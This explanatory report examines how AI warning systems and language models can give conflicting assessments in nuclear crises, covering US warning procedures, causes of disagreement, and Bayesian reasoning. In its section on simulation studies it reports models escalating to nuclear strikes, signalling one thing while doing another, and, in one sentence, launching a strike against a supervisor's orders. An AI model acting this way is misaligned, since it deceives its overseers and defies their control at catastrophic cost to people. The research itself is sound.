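# Conflicting AI warnings in a military crisis: weighing machines against each other and against human judgement

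## What counts as a machine warning, and who has to judge it?

Armed forces have relied on machines to warn them of attack since British radar stations tracked German bombers in 1940. Satellites and radars now scan for missile launches, and software helps crews tell hostile aircraft and ships from harmless ones. States are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to both tasks and using it to help write intelligence assessments. These systems can give conflicting answers about the same event, or an answer that the people on duty do not believe. In a military crisis, somebody then has minutes or hours to decide what to act on. No public record describes two AI systems giving conflicting warnings in a real crisis, so researchers rely on evidence from older machines, theory and experiments.

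In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states are in a dispute over a blockade. At 3.12 in the morning, a program that processes infrared satellite data reports a missile launch from the adversary's territory, with 87 per cent confidence. Three minutes later, a program that processes radar data reports no missile. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, has been processing intercepted messages and troop reports all week, and its latest summary rates an attack within two days as likely. The duty officer doubts all three. She remembers that in the spring the satellite program mistook a fuel-depot fire for a launch. She is not sure that the radar could have picked up a missile yet, and she suspects that the language model's rating rests on a single report that reached it by several routes.

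The programs in this story could all be right if a country has prepared for days and its missile is rising but still below the radar's horizon. They could also all be wrong. The officer cannot tell which until she knows what kind of claim each program's output represents.

### Different kinds of warning

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun. It usually comes from sensors and provides minutes of warning. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is preparing to attack. It usually comes from intelligence and can arrive hours to months ahead. In the invented case, the satellite report is a tactical warning and the language model's summary is a strategic one.

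The fullest public account of American practice is an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Peter Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that STRATCOM may since have replaced it. The instruction defined strategic warning as notice, from minutes to days or longer beforehand, that hostilities "may be imminent". Herb Lin, who reviewed the analysis, objected that this covers two different things: sensor warning of a missile attack already under way, and a mostly non-technical judgement that one is coming. The difference matters in practice because a second sensor can confirm or undercut a launch report within minutes, but no sensor measures intention.

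Either kind of warning can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist, and a miss is a real threat that produces no warning. STRATCOM's operators call a false alarm a "false report" and a miss a "mission failure". Designers can trade one error against the other by changing how much evidence a system needs before it issues a report, but STRATCOM conceded in the instruction that they can never reduce the rate of anomalous reports to zero.

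American commanders have chosen two warning standards. For missiles aimed at troops in a war zone, which arrive quickly, they adopted "assured" warning. Operators report as fast as they can, and everyone accepts more false reports because a soldier who takes shelter unnecessarily loses only a few minutes. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, because a president might respond with nuclear weapons. Hayes finds the constant insistence on "unambiguous" information misleading, "if not delusional", since real data arrive degraded. He adds that the same infrared satellites and ground station feed both systems. One flash of heat can therefore trigger an immediate alert in a war zone while the people guarding North America are still working out what it was, without either group having made a mistake.

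Machine outputs also differ in how far they go beyond the measurement. A sensor reading is the measurement itself, such as the amount of infrared light detected from one point in one second. A classification labels that reading, for example as "missile" or "sunlight on cloud". An assessment of intent is a claim about people, such as that the adversary's leaders have decided to attack. A recommended action goes further still, because it depends on what the person giving the order wants to protect and which risks they will accept.

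STRATCOM divided its warning work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites, so it already involves classification. Discrimination means sorting events that threaten US interests from those that do not, using features such as location and direction of flight. Notification means passing the result to command centres. None of these steps determines intent. A missile that could hit North America counts as a threat whether its owner meant to start a war, botched a test or lost control of a launch crew.

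So the 87 per cent in the invented case is at best the chance that the hot object was a missile. It is not the chance that the country is under attack, and it is even less a reason for any particular response. People under pressure can mistake one for another without noticing, and a display that shows a single percentage makes that mistake easier.

### From satellite to president

The American nuclear warning chain is the best documented, though other nuclear states, including China, run or are building their own. It is part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures used to warn nuclear forces and give them orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing.

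The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the network that carries warning data, called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which integrates data from ground and space sensors and has its centre at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center* page, the staff who keep the computers running there monitor the system's health and relay what the sensors report, after six to nine months of training and with 225 checklists to know. They do not judge what the data mean. The Missile Warning Center, in the same mountain, combines satellite and ground data into warnings. Its parent organisation, Space Forces - Space, runs it on behalf of US Space Command. This has changed since 2011, as STRATCOM used to perform missions that now belong to Space Command (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

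The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defence command, is responsible for validating and assessing an attack on North America and warning both governments. The 2011 instruction made STRATCOM the backup if another command could not give its assessment.

There is no official public timetable for what follows. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, set out an unofficial one for a Russian missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). His timings, given in minutes, are best read as approximations.

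| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust plume and transmits the data to several warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
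| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president receives updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
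| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The table describes launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. A president does not have to do this, and the time pressure comes almost entirely from keeping the option open. A president who keeps it open would have up to seven minutes to deliberate by Blair's figures, but two to three minutes at best by Jeffrey Lewis's estimate in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

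During the emergency conference, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes it, advisers give the president details and an assessment of the possible attack. The STRATCOM commander explains the options for retaliation, but the president alone decides. Blair adds that other senior figures sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president therefore sees no raw data and hears only a spoken summary of an assessment that rests on a classification, while the advisers best placed to question it may not be on the line.

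Earlier in the chain, more people can reject a warning. Hayes reports that in the 1980s the warning system generated a growing number of routine conferences about missile events and a fourfold increase in conferences to evaluate possible threats, of which only six went on to a full threat assessment. The instruction also contains a simpler safeguard for war-zone warnings. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves a moment but weakens the safeguard when a mistaken report would do the most harm.

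### Why the second sensor is late

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm of nuclear attack is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles. The American system uses infrared satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which detect reflected radio waves. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, as it did to Soviet satellites in 1983, but a radar would find nothing to track. Two infrared satellites viewing the same launch from different angles, which STRATCOM calls stereo coverage, can locate a plume far more accurately than one can, but both still measure heat, so something that imitates a plume well enough may deceive both.

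The two sensors also detect a missile at different times. A satellite can detect a missile's engines burning, but they burn for only the first few minutes of flight. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar in Alaska or Greenland cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the curve of the Earth. According to the National Security Archive, early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack before the satellites existed. This is consistent with Blair's timetable, in which radar detects a missile at minute 15 of a flight of up to 30 minutes, leaving up to 15 more.

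The president can learn of the attack at minute four and will have heard the options by minute ten, based on satellite data alone. Radar confirmation at minute ten would leave seven minutes, but confirmation at minute fifteen would leave only two. The president may therefore spend much of the time set aside for deliberation waiting for the evidence needed to make it worthwhile.

It also settles part of the invented case. The radar program reported "no missile" about three minutes after the satellite's report, when a distant radar would normally detect nothing even if the attack were real, so its report adds almost no information. The same report at minute sixteen would be strong evidence of a false alarm, provided that the radars were covering the right part of the sky. They might not be. Under the instruction, STRATCOM gave its top coverage rating, green, to any radar or infrared system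 that covered at least 75 per cent of the threatened area, so a system rated green could leave a quarter of the area uncovered. Some weapons may also escape both kinds of sensor. Blair judged that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

### What AI does in the chain now

The working warning system is heavily automated, but that does not mean AI runs it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a semi-automated system in which machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. The military is updating both its satellites and its radars. Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software for its warning satellites in September 2025, and Combat Forces Command accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska that December. Both systems are in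 service, but neither announcement is evidence that machine learning now decides what counts as a missile.

The clearest public case of machine learning applied to the warning chain itself is a filter for false missile tracks. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported for the Space Force that its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The total and the ratio probably count different things, because together they imply about five real events a month, while Hayes gives six to 20 missiles as the normal count for a quiet shift at the satellite ground station. The proposed algorithms examine dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and label it real or false before an operator sees it. In a proof-of-concept study on more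 than 100,000 tracks, they removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real event.

That result is useful but less complete than it sounds. At the stated ratio, an 80 per cent cut still leaves 240 false tracks for every real one. The strength of the claim that the filter lost no real events depends on how many the study contained, which Sodders does not give. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, it held only about 83 real tracks. Losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). The developers may well have included far more real tracks. But the number matters because a filter of this kind takes over some of the judging from operators, who have no chance to disagree when it wrongly discards a track.

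It is unclear whether the filter is in service. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that the contractor, Northrop Grumman, was still refining the software. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected the filter to enter use in 2025. There appears to be no public announcement that it did.

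### What the Pentagon has asked for

A more ambitious idea exists so far only as a request to industry. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited bids for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closing on 24 September. It wants software for sensor fusion, the merging of several data sources into one picture or estimate. The sources include live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software must show its reasoning, attach confidence scores, and record provenance, meaning the original data behind an assessment and how that data was processed. It must also take no more than five seconds, and preferably no more than two, to turn incoming data into something an operator can display or query.

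The unit asked for visual displays for front-line operators and for direct links to other machines to drive automated command-and-control workflows. It wanted alerts to suit an analyst who checks each one, a human who supervises, or a process that runs automatically. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the request in the context of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crews with too few interceptors have to decide quickly which incoming missiles to shoot at. That is a sensible use for such a tool. The solicitation does not mention nuclear forces, but it covers missile threats in general, and a product that fuses warning data in five seconds would clearly appeal to people higher in the chain of command.

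In nuclear warning, speed is the least convincing part of the request. On Blair's timetable, the long waits are for people to form a judgement, between minutes one and four, and for missiles to rise into radar range. Faster software might shorten the first wait but not the second.

Fusion raises a more serious difficulty, because dual phenomenology only works if somebody can tell that heat and radar evidence arrived separately. If software merges both into one score, and intelligence reports raise that score because the adversary looks threatening, a satellite glitch during a tense week may look like a confirmed attack. Tactical and strategic warning would then have reinforced each other without anyone deciding that they should. A provenance record is the obvious remedy, if an officer can read it in the time she has, and the Defense Innovation Unit rightly made provenance a requirement. An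 officer also needs a confidence score that has been tested against real outcomes, but the unit lists proof that the software performs well on representative operational test cases only among the "differentiators" that would set one bid above another. Bidders must still supply documentation for the government's own evaluation.

The wider policy is to move fast. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered seven "pace-setting" AI projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would give three million staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. The secretary told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the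 risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and asked that the department be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

That last demand matters more for warning work than the rhetoric about speed. The officer in the invented case doubted the satellite program because she remembered its mistake in the spring. If a supplier replaces the model every few months, the mistake she remembers was made by software no longer in use, and nobody yet has much experience with its replacement. The memorandum does not mention missile warning or nuclear forces, but it refers to a classified annex, so the public cannot tell how far its orders apply to the warning chain. In April 2026, the Department of the Air Force published its own "AI-first" strategy. The department includes the Space Force, which operates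 the warning satellites.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making there but remain subordinate to human authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, quotes that testimony with approval. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Space Force's false-track filter, unless NC3 excludes the warning satellites' ground stations. He saw the danger in AI's indirect entry through intelligence tools, conventional sensors and planning software, which he thought "all but certain". A president could then receive an assessment that several AI systems had shaped, from advisers who did not know this themselves. At a minimum, Shanahan wants anyone who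 uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options to be required to disclose it.

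## Why would two AI systems looking at the same crisis disagree?

An adviser who discloses that AI helped produce an assessment, as Shanahan wants, can expect the president to ask why another system produced a different one. One system may be faulty, but two systems can also disagree when both work as intended, because they take in different data, apply different rules or answer different questions.

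### How working systems come to differ

The simplest cause of disagreement is that the two systems use different sensors. A thermal camera can detect a warm engine beneath a camouflage net, while an ordinary camera records only the net. The system using the thermal camera then reports a missile launcher and the other reports an empty clearing, though both reports are consistent with what their own sensors measured.

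Two programs can also give the same data the same score and still disagree, because their operators have chosen different alarm thresholds. Suppose both give an approaching speedboat a 60 per cent chance of being hostile. A program that alerts at 50 per cent sounds an alarm, and one that alerts at 80 per cent does not. The real disagreement is between the people who chose the thresholds, over how much harm a false alarm does. This could easily happen with Palantir's MetaConstellation, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and even social media, and the company says that users can set their own rules for when it notifies them. Two headquarters could therefore run it on the same data and only one would get an alarm. An officer could spot this in seconds if the display showed scores as well as alarms.

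Differences in training data are harder to spot. Developers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so its output depends on which examples they chose. If one supplier used summer photographs of tanks in the desert and another used winter photographs of tanks in forests, the first system may miss a snow-covered column that the second one finds. One supplier may also have labelled pickup trucks with mounted guns as military vehicles, while the other labelled them as civilian.

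Sometimes neither system was trained on anything like the event. A classifier whose only classes are "fighter", "airliner" and "drone" will put a new kind of aircraft into one of them. Two such classifiers may assign the aircraft to different classes, both with high stated confidence.

Two systems can also disagree because one has an outdated database. Many identification systems compare a radar signal with a stored library of known transmitters. Suppose a navy moved a radar from an old frigate to a coastguard vessel a few months ago. A command post that updated its library last month would identify the ship as a coastguard vessel, while one that last updated a year ago would identify it as a frigate.

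An adversary may also cause disagreement on purpose. An inflatable launcher can look convincing in a photograph without giving off the heat of a real engine, so a program that processes photographs might count twelve launchers while one that processes thermal images counts seven. The disagreement is useful because it is evidence of the deception. If the adversary put a heater in each dummy, both programs would make the same wrong count.

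The most easily overlooked cause is that two systems can use the same label for different things. For example, when a foreign frigate enters a strait, one program might rate the threat as high because the ship's missiles can reach the port. Another might rate it as low because the ship has sailed the same route every month for two years. The first rating measures what the ship could do and the second measures whether its behaviour is unusual, but both appear on the screen as "threat". The ratings do not contradict each other, so more data will not reconcile them.

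### Learning to recognise a war that has never happened

Nuclear missile attacks are especially hard for learned classifiers to identify because there are no real examples. Developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. Two suppliers' classifiers could agree on every recorded test launch but disagree about a real attack because the suppliers made different assumptions about how many missiles would come at once or what decoys would fly with them.

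Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that algorithms need large amounts of data and tend to fail on anything outside it. A nuclear crisis is therefore where one should expect a catastrophic failure. Self-driving cars have plenty of data from real roads and still occasionally hit parked fire trucks. Scharre worried most about a system that performs well in peacetime, earns everyone's trust and then fails in a crisis because it has never processed such conditions.

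His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that any software that classifies an incoming missile or works out its flight path faster gives the president more time to think. She did not directly answer the point about training data, but her flight-path example suggests a reply. A rocket engine gives off heat in both peace and war. Once the engine stops burning, gravity largely determines where an unpowered warhead will fall, and software can calculate that from radar measurements without data from past wars. Launches are also not rare, as Hayes's count for a quiet shift shows.

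That reply holds for part of the task. Physics can show that an object is on course for Montana, but not whether it carries a nuclear warhead or whether anyone meant to fire it there. A gliding weapon that can steer does not follow a simple curve. The calculation also needs accurate measurements, and an attacker might jam the radars and interfere with the satellites in some combination that also has no real examples.

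Scharre's claim that AI cannot adapt to new conditions is too broad. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. Scharre's criticism is strong against a classifier with a fixed list of answers but weak against a program that solves equations of motion. A language model can usually produce a sensible-looking paragraph about an unprecedented event, but it may produce a different one if asked again.

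### Why a language model's advice changes

A language model generates text in small pieces, and at each step the software normally picks at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely continuation. At 1, it picks less likely ones more often, and a single early difference can change the rest of the answer.

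*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models that answered in their own words. Each model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning as well as phrasing. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the prompt was about responding to a specific incident than when it was about the crisis in general, probably because fewer responses then made sense. Staff can therefore get steadier advice by asking narrow questions.

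Newer models have the same problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, running every prompt five times at a temperature of one. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of these prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. These figures imply that two officers who each asked the same model the same question once would get different answers between 29 and 43 per cent of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled on every run, but two officers might also list the options in different orders.

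The choice of model also matters. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. When Jensen and colleagues compared the models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons. Google's Gemini recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model, in 58 per cent and 1.9 per cent of answers respectively, so a buyer who looked only at the first figure would think it the safest of the eight.

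The same experiment changed which country the model advised and kept the rest of the scenario the same. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether this is a bias or a fair reading of North Korea's position. Three models also recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt included a sentence about a threat to the state's survival and another that raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. In a crisis, a worried officer might well write sentences like these without realizing they could influence the model's advice.

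Even the language of the analysis can change the advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that could destroy an opponent with no risk of retaliation. In one scenario the country was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent in Japanese but rose to 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

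Poor translation does not explain the result. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, the model recommended a launch in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent when told to reason in English. With no instruction about the language of reasoning, the figure was 40 per cent, so adding one sentence that appears unrelated to nuclear policy more than doubled the launch rate. Each figure comes from only 30 runs of an artificial game in which launching always wins, so they can't be used to predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis. But two allied staffs working in different languages could plausibly get opposite advice from the same product.

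### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London, gives the most detailed account of how models differ in simulated nuclear crises. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

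On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then issued a public signal and chose a private action, and the two did not have to match. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at once, and the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, so the rules rewarded escalation. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and notified only the side that made the move.

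Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had to end after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario. The wins below don't include games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
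| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of a tactical strike in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and usually won. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never went on to all-out nuclear war. Gemini was the least predictable, and its actions matched its public signals only half the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

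Payne suspects that OpenAI's training taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gives way under enough pressure, though he says nobody outside the company can prove it. He also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. This is a serious limitation, because GPT-5.2 may have responded to the scenarios' wording as much as to the deadlines. One scenario with a deadline warned that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another said that "all options must be considered". In warning work the two effects are hard to separate anyway, because a report of incoming missiles brings both a deadline and a threat to the country's survival.

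One scenario came close to the problem of conflicting warnings. The models read that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was preparing a nuclear first strike, perhaps within hours. But the profile of one of the two states rated its intelligence on the opponent as only moderate, with significant gaps. Claude and Gemini each played that state, in separate games. In its reasoning, Claude cited the lower rating and warned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. Gemini reasoned that time for pre-emptive action was running out, and it launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. The comparison is not clean, because Gemini was playing GPT-5.2, which had by then issued a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row. Still, the games show how two models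 can give weight to different parts of the same contradictory briefing.

#### What the 95 per cent figure measures

Press coverage made the experiment's 95 per cent figure famous but confused what it measured. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opened by claiming that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios, then used the same figure for nuclear signalling. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), was no clearer, because it also quoted Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games.

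Both versions come from Payne's paper. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and 20 is also the number of games in which at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. Payne calls the second count tactical nuclear use, and in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) he writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games. But the levels he counted include two that are only threats, one to destroy cities and the other a final warning. On three occasions a side threatened a strategic attack when no one had used a nuclear weapon, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike.

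The headline about strikes is therefore more accurate than the one about signalling suggests, but it may lead readers to imagine cities being destroyed. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the accident rule turned into an all-out attack.

### Later models and simple remedies

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full tournament with newer models. The closest check comes from other researchers, who have tested GPT-5.2 in different games. GPT-5.2 was very restrained in Payne's games without deadlines, but it recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, where it had one move left and faced no retaliation. It is therefore hard to call any model cautious or aggressive without specifying the conditions.

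The broader finding, that models tend to escalate, has held across several generations of models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and found that all five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models, including some that reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some runs a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

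Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, think such findings have caused too much alarm. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they reran one of Rivera's scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried simple remedies that ordinary users could apply. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding a short instruction to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

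The experiment covered one model and ten runs per setting, but it shows that users have real influence over the advice they get. It is unclear whether this influence improves the advice, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a real attack may call for a forceful response. Users' influence is also a new cause of disagreement. If one headquarters has a standing instruction to look for ways to de-escalate and another has one to preserve military options, the same model may give them opposite advice without either commander knowing why.

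A low temperature makes a model repeat itself, including its mistakes, so agreement between repeated runs is very little evidence that the answer is right. It also does not make different models agree. Elbaum and Panter note that all seven models in an earlier benchmark led by Benjamin Jensen ran at a temperature of zero and still differed substantially.

### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

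The officer in the invented case needs to know what kind of disagreement she has before she looks for more evidence. The disagreement between the satellite and radar programs was about data, because a missile might not yet have climbed into the radar's view. The satellite program's mistake over the fuel-depot fire was a classification error. Her doubts about the language model's summary concern the adversary's intent. The table sorts disagreements into four kinds, but a real one may involve several.

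| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the systems took in different measurements or records | A thermal camera detects an engine and an ordinary camera records only a net | The raw readings, with their times; what each sensor could cover at that moment; the date of each database; a new reading from another sensor |
| Classification: the systems put different labels on the same data | One program labels a flash as a missile and another labels it as a fire | The scores behind the labels and the alarm thresholds; how each program has performed on similar events; a measurement of something else, such as whether the object moves along a missile's path |
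| Intent: the systems agree on what is happening but differ on what the adversary plans | One model treats troop movements as an exercise and another treats them as preparation for an attack | Independent intelligence on orders and preparations; signs that should appear if an attack were coming and have not; direct contact with the adversary. The answer may not come in time |
| Recommended action: the systems agree on the facts and the adversary's plans but give different advice | One model recommends waiting and another recommends a strike | A comparison of the goals, deadlines and instructions in each prompt, and repeat runs with the same wording, can explain the difference. Evidence alone cannot settle which risks to accept, so the person with authority has to decide |

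## How much should a second machine's answer change the estimate?

Even when new evidence could settle a disagreement, an officer still has to work out how far each machine's answer should move her estimate. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule. She starts with the base rate, which is how probable the threat was before the warning arrived, and adjusts it by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given output is if the threat is real than if it is not.

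The calculation is easiest with odds. A 20 per cent chance of rain is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. Each new piece of evidence then takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### One alarm, then two

All the numbers in this example are invented. On any one occasion, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. Two warning programs each detect 99 per cent of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of occasions without an attack. An alarm is therefore 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times (99 divided by 0.1).

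Suppose one program sounds an alarm. The odds of an attack rise from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 101, or a probability of roughly 1 per cent. Counting cases shows why the probability is so low even with such an accurate program. Ten million occasions would include 100 attacks. The program would detect 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so any given alarm is almost certainly false.

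Then the second program sounds an alarm too. If the programs' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, the officer multiplies the odds by 990 again. They are now about 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of 91 per cent. Over the ten million occasions, both programs would sound an alarm for 98 real attacks and on only ten occasions when there was no attack.

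If the second program stays silent instead, the estimate falls to 0.01 per cent. Silence has a probability of 1 per cent during an attack and 99.9 per cent otherwise, so it divides the odds by about 100. The estimate is still ten times the base rate, so the officer should not be completely reassured. Silence counts as evidence only if the program could have detected an attack. The radar program's early "no missile" in the invented case therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the officer could ignore it.

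The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the two programs making errors independently. Suppose the second program repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both suppliers used the same data on sunlit clouds. Joint false alarms then rise from ten to about 5,000, and the chance of an attack after two alarms falls to only 2 per cent. Disagreement keeps far more of its value, because the chance after one alarm and one silence changes only from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. That it can stay informative even when shared errors make agreement nearly worthless is a good reason not to hide it from the people on duty.

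### The same alarms in a crisis

In a crisis, the officer might reasonably put the base rate at 1 in 1,000, and the outputs of the same programs would then support very different conclusions.

| What the programs report | Chance of attack, base rate 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack, base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no answer yet from the other | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 91% | 99.9% |
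| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 2% | 66% |
| One alarm and one silence, independent errors | 0.01% | 1% |
| One alarm and one silence, half of false alarms shared | 0.02% | 2% |

A single alarm that would almost certainly be false in calm times has an even chance of being real in a crisis. This is reasonable if the adversary really has become a hundred times more likely to attack. But a crisis may also change how often the programs make mistakes, since both sides fly more aircraft, move more equipment and jam more signals. If false alarms become ten times as common, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls to 99, and the probability of an attack after one alarm is 9 per cent instead of 50.

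The officer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. She may have raised the base rate because of a language model's summary, and that summary may already include earlier output from the satellite program. Copies of a report cause the same problem. If one intercepted message multiplies the odds of an attack by five, an analyst who mistakes three copies of it for three sources will multiply the odds by 125.

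### Requiring both alarms, or only one

Commanders may prefer following a fixed rule to doing a calculation in the middle of the night. With two programs, the obvious rules are to act only if both warn or to act if either does. The percentages below are for the same invented programs. Misses are percentages of attacks, and false alarms are percentages of occasions without an attack.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half of them shared |
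|---|---|---|---|
| Use one program | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Act if both warn | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| Act if either warns | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

If the two programs' errors are independent, requiring both alarms before acting doubles the misses but cuts false alarms a thousandfold, while acting on either alarm almost eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms. If the programs share half of their false alarms, requiring both cuts false alarms only by half.

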